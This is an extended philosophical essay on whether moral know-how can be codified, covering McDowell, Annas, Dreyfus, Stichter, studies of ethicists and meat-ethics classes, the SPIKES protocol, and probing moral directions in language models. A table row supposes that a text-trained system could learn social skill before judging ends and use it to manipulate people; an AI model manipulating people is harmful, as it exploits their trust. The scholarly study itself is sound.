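McDowell thinks it quite implausible that anyone could fit an adult moral outlook into general principles. However thoughtfully people drew up a code, they would eventually meet cases in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong, even though they had not changed their minds about anything. If he is right, this sensitivity does not work by deducing what to do from a principle and the facts of the case. The rule on the doctor's card, "First ask the family what they have already heard," is a good one, but it fails when the wife meets the doctor at the door and says, "Just tell me." Adding an exception for that case would still leave others that nobody had foreseen.

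This is an appeal to plausibility rather than a proof, and McDowell spends most of his effort on the assumption that makes people resist it, which is that anyone who acts consistently must be following a rule that can be stated. He replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. The pupil thinks he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1000 was correct, so nothing in it could have shown that he would go on differently from us. McDowell thinks we can rely on one another not to do this because we share a sense of what is similar to what, which comes from living a human life among other people. If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, we can't fault a moral judgement for depending on it too.

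A teacher can draw on the same shared sense. She tells or shows the pupil what to do in a few cases, with some explanation of why, and the pupil goes on to handle new ones without further advice. McDowell finds this remarkable, but he thinks it would be no less remarkable if the pupil had guessed a universal formula that the teacher could not state. He also thinks a skilful description of a case may persuade someone who has failed to see what matters in it, although it can't compel them as a proof would.

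### No finite rule, and no set of examples

McDowell holds that no finite rule captures what a virtuous person knows, but not that no set of examples can teach it. These two claims are easy to confuse. To state them precisely, let V(s) be what a virtuous person would do in situation s.

- *No finite rule captures it*: for every rule that someone could write down, there is a situation s in which applying the rule mechanically gives something other than V(s).
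- *No set of examples can teach it*: whatever finite set of examples a learner studies, the learner will not go on to do V(s) reliably in new situations.

Even if moral know-how cannot be stated as rules, it does not follow that examples cannot convey it, because learners bring a good deal of their own to the examples. Nobody has written a usable definition of a handwritten 7, yet children and computer programs learn to recognize one from examples. Examples can also fail where a rule succeeds. Wittgenstein's pupil added 2 correctly five hundred times, then began adding 4 after reaching 1000.

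A computer program is a finite set of instructions, so a program that always agreed with V would seem to be the very rule that McDowell says nobody can write. *Virtues and rules* points out that everybody has to accept that there are moral rules in a thin sense, because a reason that counts in one case must count in any case exactly like it. The remaining dispute is about how fine-grained the rules are. A list of every situation a person will ever meet, with the right action beside each, would also be a finite rule, though a useless one. McDowell's claim is worth arguing about only if it concerns principles that people could state, understand and apply. The billions of parameters in a language model are not such a principle, so a model that agreed with good judges would not refute him.

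### Whether experts can give reasons

Annas thinks that a kind person should be able to say quite a lot about why she acted, even if she was not consulting rules. In *Practical Expertise*, a chapter of Bengson and Moffett's *Knowing How* (2012), she contrasts skill with routine. A driver on a familiar route may find herself at the usual entrance to the car park although she knows it is closed. But if a pianist decides to play a movement more romantically than usual and finds at the end that she has played it the old way, her expertise has failed. Both the driver and the pianist act without stopping to think, but a skilled pianist's playing still responds to her thoughts about the piece.

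Annas explains the difference by how the pianist learned. An apprentice plumber has to know why a pipe goes a certain way, or she will lay it the same way in a house where it should go differently. As she improves, she stops running through the reasons. In Annas's words, they "have effaced themselves", but they come back when a problem is hard or a learner asks. Annas admits that some experts are poor teachers. But we soon lose confidence in a plumber who can't explain anything about how he fixed a leak, and Annas suspects that such people have a routine or a natural talent instead of a skill.

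The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that experts stop relying on reasons. *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991) describes five stages of learning, mostly with examples from driving and chess.

1. *Novice*. The learner follows rules about features that anybody can recognise without experience. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, and stalls on a hill when the car is loaded.
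2. *Advanced beginner*. After enough examples, the learner recognises things that no one has defined, such as the sound of a straining engine, and follows maxims that mention them.
3. *Competence*. There is now too much to attend to, so the learner chooses a plan and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it. Nobody can give her a rule for choosing, so she feels responsible for the outcome, and mistakes hurt.
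4. *Proficiency*. She sees straight away what matters but still has to work out what to do. On a wet bend she senses that she is going too fast, then decides whether to brake.
5. *Expertise*. She sees what to do as well, and her foot simply lifts off the accelerator.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus wanted to show how little an expert depends on conscious analysis. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers that arrived about once a second. Kaplan more than held his own. But the test involved only one player, in a game where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and it does not show how much analysis he needed to become an expert.

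Dreyfus and Dreyfus give the example of a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks where the child's friend is, the child tells the truth, and the friend dies. Out of guilt, the child adopts a better maxim, never to lie except when the truth might seriously hurt someone. That maxim sometimes leads to regret too, and after enough experience the grown person tells the truth or lies as the situation demands, without using a maxim. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say we should expect this progression *if* ethics is a skill like driving. They still expect experts to deliberate when two responses seem equally compelling or when others disagree with them, but by re-examining how they see the situation instead of looking up a principle. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) calls this "perspectival deliberation".

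A driver who skids off the road knows that something has gone wrong, but in ethics, Dreyfus and Dreyfus define expert performance as whatever accepted ethical experts do and approve of. They admit that this definition is circular but think the circularity is harmless. It is more of a problem if the accepted experts are wrong. Selinger and Crease (2002), in *Dreyfus on expertise*, complain that one would never imagine from Dreyfus's account that experts could endanger society.

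The evidence on whether experts can explain themselves is mixed. Stichter describes Patricia Benner's research on nurses with a record of life-saving decisions in emergencies, who often could not fully say how they had known what to do. Their judgements carried less weight than doctors' because people assumed that nurses who could not explain a decision lacked knowledge. Stichter adds that the explanations experts do give are often inconsistent with what observers see them doing. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that, among people interviewed by the psychologist Carol Gilligan, those who relied on intuition offered banalities such as trying to make the world a better place when asked for the principles behind their moral responses. These findings count against requiring experts to explain themselves fully, but Annas requires only that they be able to say something helpful, which the nurses may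 well have done. They also give reason for caution about written guidance, since the reasons a good nurse writes down may not be what guides her.

### Trained perception

Hasselberger (2017), in *Knowing More than We Can Tell*, argues that Annas's account of how people act well without deliberating is too intellectual and that Dreyfus's is not intellectual enough. He draws on Wittgenstein's remarks about what people can discern before they reflect, and distinguishes knowledge that a person can state from a broader understanding that uses concepts but need not be expressed in sentences.

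A doctor may see that a son's smile is forced without being able to say what is wrong with it. Her perception is more than a reflex, because she could not have seen this without some idea of what it is to put on a brave face for one's mother. Experience has trained her perception, and she understands what she sees even when she can't explain it. This account seems to describe Benner's nurses better than either of its rivals, but it makes understanding harder to verify. If someone can't explain what she did, the best way to tell understanding from a lucky knack is probably to change the details of the case and see whether her response changes as it should.

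### Skills left unused, and skills misused

The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished skill from virtue by noting that a half-hearted performance doesn't make a tennis player less skilled, whereas a half-hearted effort to save a life reveals a fault of character. Stichter, in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, answers with another remark of Watson's, that one can be good at tennis without being a good tennis player, because a good player is also committed to the game. Likewise, a surgeon who operates half-heartedly is a bad doctor, however well she can operate when she tries. *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy* develops this idea into an account that compares virtue to being good in a role that involves a skill, rather than to having the skill itself. This account fits the case of a doctor who knows exactly what to say to a patient's family but sends a junior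 colleague to say it, because she has the skill but falls short in her role.

Stichter also argues that nobody becomes or remains an expert without a strong and lasting motivation to do well. This is plausible for people because they have to keep themselves practising for years, but that reason doesn't apply to a machine, whose developers can train it whether or not it cares about anything.

Deliberate misuse is a harder problem for the skill model. Aristotle remarked that someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who cannot help it in a craft, but worse in virtue. A teacher who misspells a word to test the class can still spell, but someone who humiliates a guest on purpose is not showing mastery of kindness. People who lack virtue can also have the perceptiveness it needs. Annas notes that a cruel person may understand other people's psychology as well as a tactful person does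 and use that understanding to hurt them. Stichter makes a similar point about generosity, since knowing what people need also helps someone take advantage of them.

Perhaps, then, know-how is the wrong category. Yong Huang, in *Is There Something More Than Knowing-how and Knowing-that?*, points out that people can know that they ought to love their parents, and know how to (by keeping them warm in winter and cool in summer, for example), and still not love them. The Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming thought that real moral knowledge includes an inclination to act on it. McDowell similarly holds that anyone who fails to act as a virtuous person would does not see the situation quite as she does, because some other desire has clouded their view of it. A swindler who clearly sees that a widow is lonely seems to be a counterexample. McDowell could reply that the swindler sees her loneliness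 as an opening and not as a reason to comfort her. But then seeing a situation as a virtuous person does already involves caring about the right things, and an accurate account of what the widow feels is no evidence of that. We therefore need to separate *analytical* moral competence (recognising and understanding moral reasons) from *practical* moral competence (being disposed to act on them).

### Where practical wisdom goes beyond skill

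Practical wisdom is traditionally the good judgement that guides all the virtues. Stichter thinks most of it is ordinary expertise. He borrows a case from Rosalind Hursthouse in which two people want equally to save a child from a fast river. One jumps straight in and can't catch up with the child. The other runs along the bank until she is well ahead of the child, then jumps. She has the kind of knowledge that skills provide, which is how to reach a goal they both share.

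Judging which goals are worth having is different. A tennis player need not decide whether tennis matters in order to play well. If she misses her match to help at a car accident, she has judged wisely but has not become a better tennis player. Someone could likewise work hard to become an expert in deceptive advertising, when a wise person would give it up. Jason Swartwood objects that experts do weigh goals, since a firefighter may have to choose between securing someone's safety and getting the fire under control. Stichter replies that the firefighter is balancing fixed goals, not asking whether they are worth pursuing. This distinction is hard to draw in practice, because a firefighter who decides how much risk a house is worth has made a judgement about what matters in life. Stichter's stronger argument is that skills improve through feedback, and "acting well, all things considered"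 is too vague a target for anyone to tell reliably whether they have hit it.

Stichter adopts Susan Wolf's view that practical wisdom is a body of knowledge about what is valuable, rather than a further skill. It has to be a single body of knowledge because values are relative to one another. Knowing what money is worth, for instance, requires knowing when to spend it on somebody's safety. A person can have this knowledge and still lack courage, since knowing that something is worth a risk does not make anyone willing to take it. Communities can also get values badly wrong. Stichter cites Nancy Snow on how false beliefs about women and enslaved African Americans produced false accounts of what virtue was for them, which benefited the people who held those beliefs. Somebody who learned how to act from the letters of such a society might become expert at acting on its mistaken values.

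### Machines that follow rules, and machines that learn from cases

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account. Its two basic approaches are *top-down*, in which programmers write the principles, and *bottom-up*, in which the machine learns from cases. Hybrid systems combine them.

A top-down program is a novice in the sense used by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, who compare the novice to a computer following a program. It needs rules about features it can detect, so it can't follow "avoid causing needless distress" if it can't recognise distress. McDowell's argument applies fully to such a program, because it does apply its rules mechanically. Hand-written rules still have a limited use. Aristotle thought that some acts, such as murder and theft, are always wrong, and a program could contain a short list of prohibitions, understood as only a part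 of virtue.

Bottom-up systems avoid McDowell's objection. In the mid-2000s the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, without giving it any principle for telling them apart. Uncodifiability doesn't imply that this must fail. But as Wittgenstein's pupil illustrates, many ways of going on fit the same cases. If every liar in the training cases is also a swindler, a network may learn to classify swindling as unacceptable and other lies as acceptable. A human pupil would usually avoid this mistake because he shares the teacher's sense of which cases are alike. A machine has to acquire that sense, and more cases help only if they vary in the right respects.

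Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built a hybrid at about the same time. Their program, MedEthEx, advised on what to do when a patient refuses treatment. It started with a list of duties, such as avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy, and learned how to resolve conflicts between them from cases that ethicists had judged. The result was a principle that people could read and argue with, which is the sort of thing Annas wants from an expert. But for each case, someone had to tell the program how far each option satisfied or violated each duty. People had therefore already done the noticing, which McDowell and Hasselberger regard as the central part of moral skill.

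Language models learn mostly from the bottom up. Pretraining gives them a vast number of cases, few of them labelled, mixed in with people's rules and reasons. Developers can then add principles in ordinary language, as Anthropic does with the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. Unlike older top-down programming, this relies on the model to interpret the words. McDowell says that any statement of how to live depends on a hearer who has "cottoned on" and can supply the "and so on". If a model can do that, written principles may help it a great deal, even though no moral code can be applied mechanically.

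McDowell and the others were writing about people, so the predictions below about a system trained only on text are inferences from their views.

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell: virtue is a sensitivity that no code captures | Mechanical rules fail in unforeseen cases. Examples with some talk about why work better, as far as the system shares our sense of what is similar. | A short code, applied mechanically, matches good judges in new cases. |
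| Annas: skill requires a grasp of reasons | Training on cases with reasons beats training on the same cases without them. A system that chooses well can explain its choices. | Reasons add nothing, or good choices come with explanations that don't fit them. |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus: expertise comes from involvement and regret | The system stops at about competence, because it has never lived with the outcome of a choice. | It responds like an expert in complex cases without any such experience. |
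| Hasselberger: expertise is trained perception, only partly sayable | The system does well when the description already picks out what matters, and worse when it has to notice this for itself. | It notices unmarked details as reliably as marked ones. |
| Stichter: virtue is skill guided by practical wisdom | The system learns to read people and find effective words before it learns to judge ends, and can use the skill to manipulate. | Judgement about ends improves just as fast as social skill. |

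Any test of these predictions needs new cases. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg measured moral development by asking people whether a man called Heinz should save his wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. Writers have discussed Heinz for decades, so a language model's training data very probably includes many discussions of the case. A good answer about Heinz might therefore show no more understanding than Ryle's chess player showed by learning maxims by heart.

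## What people learn about acting well from reading

Professional ethicists have probably read more about right and wrong than anybody else. If this reading made people better, ethicists should generally behave better than their colleagues. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent several years checking whether they do.

### Ethicists and their colleagues

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, describe four things that might happen to people who study ethics. They might discover moral truths and act on them, discover such truths without changing their behavior, get better at justifying whatever they were going to do anyway, or change neither their opinions nor their conduct. Only the first would lead us to expect ethicists to behave better than other professors, assuming they think more about everyday moral questions and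 were not worse people to begin with.

*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compares ethicists with other groups on 18 measures. Some came from records, such as who had voted and who had paid a conference fee. For others, the researchers sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, counted the cups that audiences left behind after conference sessions, or asked professors when they had last spoken to their mothers. Ethicists did not differ significantly from the comparison groups on 15 measures, and two measures of charity gave conflicting results. The last measure, missing library books, was unfavorable to ethicists. Among fairly obscure philosophy books that were off the shelf, 8.5% of the ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the others, though the borrowers need not all have been ethicists.

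Schwitzgebel and Rust then pooled 17 of the measures, for a total of about 18,000 observations. Ethicists fell short of the norm in 20.8% of cases and other philosophers in 21.1%. If this mix of measures is representative, the true difference is probably no more than 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour or 0.8 points against them.

Ethicists did hold stricter opinions. In a survey of 573 professors, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other subjects. Across all the issues in the survey, professors' moral opinions correlated only weakly with their behavior in every group, at around 0.2.

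On meat, at least, this looks most like the second possibility, in which people reach a moral conclusion and carry on as before. Analytical moral competence seems to have grown without much growth in practical competence. Later surveys of professors in German-speaking countries and in China also mostly found no difference in behaviour, although vegetarianism was a partial exception in both. A more serious limitation is that Schwitzgebel and Rust chose behaviour that was convenient to count. They point out that they never looked at whether ethicists speak more gently to their children, which is much closer to the know-how at issue here than paying a conference fee is.

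### What students bought for lunch

Comparing professors cannot show how a particular text affects a reader. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment on this question in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film with footage from farms. The other groups did the same with an article and a film about giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who read Rachels to buy less meat afterwards. Schwitzgebel, thinking of the ethics professors, expected no detectable difference.

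The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They looked separately at purchases of $4.99 or more, about the price of a cheeseburger, to leave out most snacks and drinks.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the experiment with some changes. All 730 students they analysed read Rachels, but only about half saw the film. Everyone who taught the meat sessions in the first experiment was vegetarian, but this time most of the teaching assistants were not. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 students not taking the courses.

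| Students | Purchases containing meat, before and after | The same, for purchases of $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: meat ethics | 28% → 25% | 52% → 45% |
| 2020: charity | 28% → 29% | 52% → 52% |
| 2023: reading, discussion and film | 30% → 21% | 51% → 37% |
| 2023: reading and discussion | 30% → 25% | 50% → 47% |
| 2023: not on the courses | 31% → 30% | 52% → 53% |

So Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. The students cut down on meat a little, and in the first experiment the reduction seems to have lasted for at least several weeks. Hardly anyone gave it up altogether. The effect of reading and discussion without the film is uncertain, since it was barely statistically significant for all purchases and not significant for the larger ones. In the first experiment, students also got $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and just 10% of those who used them chose a vegetarian meal,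 whichever topic they had studied.

Students' opinions changed more than their purchases did. In the first experiment, 43% of the students who had studied meat ethics agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. In the second, agreement rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference. But students' opinions were only weakly correlated with what they bought (−0.13 in the first experiment). It is therefore unclear whether Rachels's argument, disgust, or the company of disapproving classmates changed what students ate. The questionnaire also did not test moral understanding in Hills's sense, which requires much more than agreeing with a conclusion.

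Reading a moral argument can also make people less willing to act on it. Students who had read Singer's case against spending on luxuries were less inclined to say they would avoid such spending than students who had read about meat. Singer's readers may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

Neither experiment had a group that only read. *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing text by itself. The researchers stopped students on an American campus and gave each one of two pamphlets at random. One, from an activist group, described factory farms and asked readers to stop eating meat. The other described the mistreatment of dogs by breeders. The researchers tracked about 200,000 meals eaten by the 685 participants over two years. They found no overall effect on meat eating, and could rule out an effect of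 1.9 percentage points or more with 95% confidence. At first, men ate slightly less poultry and fish and women ate slightly less beef, but these changes disappeared after two months, and the researchers were not confident that another trial would find the same pattern.

In an earlier experiment, three of the same researchers had found that meat fell from about 58% to 54% of students' purchases after a class of about 55 minutes on its effects on climate and health. The difference between the class and a pamphlet may be due to how carefully people read, since a student has some reason to read an article that a tutor has set, while a pamphlet from a stranger is easy to throw away. The results therefore don't establish that text needs a teacher and a discussion to have any effect.

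These studies at least measure what people did. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found that very large changes in what viewers intended to eat did not alter what they ate, so a study that measured only intentions would have judged the film a success.

Eating less meat is also an unusually easy moral change to carry out. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, noting that it would be much harder to measure whether someone had acted on a decision to "be kinder". Every student already knew how to order a cheese sandwich, just as Hannah could already press the buttons on the door, so the article had to give them a reason, and perhaps some motivation, but not a new skill.

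### Six steps for breaking bad news

Telling a patient that a treatment has failed takes skill, and doctors have written down a good deal of it. *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000) is a fuller version of the doctor's card imagined earlier. It sets out a protocol for talking to cancer patients, and its name comes from the initials of the protocol's six steps.

1. *Setting up the interview.* The doctor rehearses the conversation mentally and finds a private room, or at least draws the curtains around the bed. She has tissues ready, sits down, and silences her pager or hands it to a colleague.
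2. *Perception.* Before telling the patient anything, she asks what he has already heard and what he makes of it.
3. *Invitation.* She asks how much he wants to know. If he doesn't want the details, she offers to answer questions later or to speak to a relative.
4. *Knowledge.* She warns him that bad news is coming, then gives it in small pieces and plain words ("spread" instead of "metastasized"), checking that he follows. She avoids being too blunt, and does not tell him that there is nothing more she can do.
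5. *Emotions.* She watches for his reaction, names the emotion to herself and works out the reason for it, asking him if she isn't sure. After giving him a moment, she says something to show that she has understood, such as "I wish the news were better."
6. *Strategy and summary.* She asks whether he is ready to talk about what happens next. If he is, they discuss a plan, and she checks that he has not misunderstood what treatment can achieve.

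Baile and colleagues presented the protocol at a symposium for cancer specialists in 1998 and polled the audience. About 95% thought it practical. When asked which step would be hardest, 52% chose the fifth, responding to emotions, and 2% chose the first. Few had received formal teaching in breaking bad news, and about four in ten had neither been taught nor sat in while another doctor did it.

The audience was predicting what it would find difficult, but the prediction makes sense if the first step is like the door code and the fifth is like the bicycle. The fifth comes with a table of suitable phrases, which a doctor could memorize. She would still have to see that a silent patient is frightened and not just tired, and then say the words without sounding rehearsed.

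Baile and colleagues taught the protocol in workshops that included role play. They tested the doctors on paper before and afterwards, and found that they had become more confident in most of the skills. This is weak evidence of improvement, because doctors can become more confident without becoming more skilled. The protocol's designers acknowledged that it was not based entirely on data and they did not yet know whether patients would find the approach useful.

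### Training with practice

Better evidence on doctors' behaviour comes from trials that filmed them. *Efficacy of a Cancer Research UK communication skills training model for oncologists* (Fallowfield, Jenkins and colleagues, 2002) reports a trial that randomly assigned 160 cancer doctors from 34 British centres to an intensive three-day course, written feedback, both or neither. The researchers filmed each doctor with six to ten real patients before the training and three months after it. The tapes showed that the course had improved the doctors' communication (*Enduring impact of communication skills training*, 2003), so these practising specialists evidently still had something to learn after years of seeing patients.

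The training seems to have changed attitudes as well. *Communication skills training for health professionals working with cancer patients*, an account of the work written for REF, Britain's national assessment of research, reports that trained doctors were more likely to agree that patients' psychological and social concerns matter alongside the disease. It also cites two systematic reviews that judged only three of more than 50 published evaluations of such courses to be adequate, including Lesley Fallowfield's. The team had an interest in mentioning this, but it suggests that little of the research on communication training is very reliable.

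Bragard, Servotte and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking bad news in the emergency department*, studied 80 less experienced doctors and trainees. About half took an online course followed by two hours of role play, and the rest received neither. Three weeks later, everyone broke bad news to two actors playing relatives, and experts who did not know who had been trained rated recordings of these conversations. The two groups had started at a similar level, and the trained group improved more.

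None of this shows that reading alone would have failed. Bragard and colleagues' trial combined an online course with role play, so either could explain the result. *Efficacy of a Short Role-Play Training on Breaking Bad News* (Servotte, Bragard and colleagues, 2019) compared four hours of simulation with ordinary time on an emergency ward, where doctors had no formal teaching on the subject. The written feedback in Fallowfield and colleagues' trial was based on each doctor's own performance, which makes it very different from a manual. To find out what practice adds, researchers would need to give one group SPIKES to read and another SPIKES with role play, then film both.

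The outcomes that changed were doctors' confidence, some of their attitudes and their behaviour on film. The effect on patients is less certain. An observer can count a doctor's open questions on a tape, but may not be able to tell from it whether the family went home feeling that somebody had cared about them.

### Readers with an upbringing

Everyone in these studies already had considerable moral ability before they read anything. Rachels's students had learned as children that suffering is bad and that people need a good reason for causing it, so he only had to connect this to what they ate. Haile and colleagues found that the people who did eat less meat in the months after getting the pamphlet were those who called themselves vegetarians, had been thinking more about how farms treat animals, or were willing to make big changes in their lives. SPIKES is also written for readers who can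 already recognize sadness and would rather not make it worse.

The experiments therefore measure how much reading a few pages adds to an ordinary moral upbringing. A learner who had only text would have to get that upbringing from text too, and the studies of students and doctors provide almost no evidence about whether it could. In this respect, studying human readers makes text seem more powerful than it is.

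Studies of students and ethicists may also make the effect of reading look weaker than it is. A student who reads one article about eating meat has years of eating habits to overcome and friends who still eat meat. Schwitzgebel has suggested that ethicists behave like other professors partly because people tend to conform to those around them, whatever their private opinions. Another philosopher, Eddy Nahmias, has suggested that philosophy may already have changed ethicists as much as it was going to when they were undergraduates. A language model in pretraining has no settled habits, and it takes in far more text than any ethicist could read, including many conversations between people who were not trying to teach anything. Ethicists' behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on moral writing will fail to act on it. It does show that people can hold sound moral opinions and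 still behave quite ordinarily, which is a good reason not to judge a model's behaviour by its answers to moral questions.

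## How training on text can instil rules that no sentence states

Most of the text used to train language models wasn't written to teach anyone how to behave. Someone writing to a bereaved friend, for example, offers sympathy before asking who will collect the car, but doesn't explain why. A model can still learn this order during pretraining, because learning it improves the model's predictions of such letters.

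### A hundred letters

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average of the −log *p* penalties as small as possible. Written out in full, that average is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the i-th of the N words (strictly, tokens) in the training text, and p_θ is the probability that the model gave it after processing the words before it. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits, so a word that the model gave a probability of ½ has a penalty of one bit.

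Suppose a collection contains 100 letters of condolence, each of which offers sympathy and also deals with practical matters such as the funeral. No letter says "offer sympathy before practical matters", but 90 of them do things in that order. A predictor that has picked up no pattern gives each order a probability of ½, so this choice costs it one bit per letter. If it instead gives the sympathy-first order a probability *q*, the average cost is

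−0.9 log₂ q − 0.1 log₂ (1 − q)

The average loss is smallest when *q* is 0.9, at about 0.47 bits. Raising *q* further increases the loss, to about 0.68 bits at 0.99, because each of the ten exceptions then adds much more to it. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion found in the letters, and the model ends up following a rule that nobody wrote down.

The model learns what is usual, which may not be good. If 90 of the letters had told the widow that her husband's death was for the best, the same training would have taught the model to expect that. Nothing in the training objective marks the other ten letters as mistakes, so the model learns from them too. If it writes by drawing words at random according to its probabilities, it will put the practical matters first about one time in ten.

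Perhaps the ten exceptions aren't mistakes. Suppose they all came from solicitors and had a letterhead at the top. A model that connects the letterhead with the order can bring its loss on this choice close to zero. So the objective also rewards learning when people depart from a custom, which is a large part of tact. But the model may pick up an irrelevant feature that merely coincides with the right answer. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a program that identified pictures of horses by a watermark that was on all the horse pictures in its training set. Similarly, a model might learn that "sorry" belongs in the first line and learn nothing else about sympathy.

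Learning the order also reduces the training loss only slightly, by about half a bit per letter, when the loss on the whole letter may be hundreds of bits. A blunder that is possible in only one letter in ten thousand hardly affects the average loss, however much it would hurt the person who received that letter.

### Grammar as the clearest case

English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but few could state the rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained such abilities by saying speakers have tacit knowledge of their grammar. Language models have acquired much of the same grammar from text. According to Budding, there is fairly robust evidence that these models represent grammatical rules, but research on how they represent facts and meanings is at an earlier stage.

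Grammar is an unusually favourable case, though. Almost every sentence is evidence about it, and what competent speakers usually say, such as the order in which they put adjectives, is very close to what is correct. Neither is true of morals. A whole society can be wrong, for example, about how to treat its servants.

It is also hard to say *which* rule somebody has learned. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected to Chomsky that many different sets of rules would describe a speaker's behaviour equally well. If she can't state any of them, what makes one set the one that guides her? We can ask the same about a model that always puts sympathy first.

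### Davies's definition of tacit knowledge

Budding applies the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge to language models. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not stored explicitly but something inside the system corresponds to it and causes the behaviour that matches it. Tacit knowledge therefore falls between explicit knowledge, where a program looks up a stored rule, and mere conformity, which requires only that a system's behaviour match the rule. A network that tells cats from dogs might conform to a rule about the shape of their ears and equally to one about their pupils. Davies's notion is more technical than Polanyi's, and Budding leaves open whether it should be called "knowledge".

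Budding illustrates Davies's three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

- *Semantic description*: the network's inputs and outputs stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower obviously do.
- *Causal systematicity*: one mechanism handles all the inputs that share a pattern. Every sentence about the Eiffel Tower goes through the same mechanism on its way to "Paris". A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give identical answers and still fail this condition.
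- *Syntactic structure*: inputs with a similar meaning share some property that sends them to the same mechanism. (This has nothing to do with grammar.)

The second condition provides a reply to Quine, because an experimenter can interfere with the mechanism. If a single mechanism handles the Eiffel Tower, altering it should change the answers to all the sentences about the tower. In the network that memorised its answers, altering one answer would leave the others unchanged.

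Davies himself thought that neural networks fail the third condition. The word "coffee" produces a slightly different pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs have no exact property in common. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar. Language models convert words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. Relaxing the condition this way seems reasonable, provided that similar inputs go through the same mechanism.

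As evidence that they do, Budding cites a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, to change single facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The edited model generally gave the new answer to paraphrases of the original sentence too, and its answers on other subjects mostly stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Another team later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where the mechanism is. A similar test for the letters would find whatever makes a model put sympathy first, suppress it, and check whether the order changes in letters to widows, colleagues and strangers alike.

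### Moral directions inside models

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers look for directions in this space that correspond to concepts.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, reported a "moral direction" in BERT, an early model that learned to fill in missing words. They gave it questions such as "Should I lie?" for a chosen set of verbs, found the direction along which BERT's outputs varied most, and scored other phrases by their position along it. The scores correlated with people's yes-or-no answers at 0.78 for a group of 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people online. "Killing time" scored as mildly good and "killing people" scored lowest. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, the same as stealing, while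 the online group gave it 0.8. "Helping old people" scored barely above zero. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation was moderate at best. Schramowski and colleagues warned that such models should not give people moral advice.

A single scale from bad to good is also a crude summary of morality. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for finer distinctions, using a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into six "foundations": care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson used 32 pairs of sentences to train a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in a model's activations that separates moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The three models were all from the OLMo family and had only been pretrained.

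The probes classified new sentences almost perfectly, but Reblitz-Richardson (2026) points out in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* that probe accuracy levels off within the first few thousand steps of pretraining, so it can't be used to distinguish a model near the start of its training from a finished one. The angles between the six directions are more informative. They are measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average would be close to 1 if a model had one undifferentiated idea of morality and close to 0 if it had six unrelated ideas. In the smallest model it was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes for non-moral features such as tense and topic, so the moral directions are distinct but have something in common.

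This arrangement appeared early in training. The average similarity between foundations was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, and fell to 0.29 by step 36,000 as the foundations gradually separated. The model most consistently paired care with sanctity, perhaps because people write about both in terms of protection. The arrangement did not match the psychologists' theory, which groups care with fairness and liberty, and sanctity with loyalty and authority. However, with only six foundations, the statistical test could not have confirmed the theory's grouping even if it had been present.

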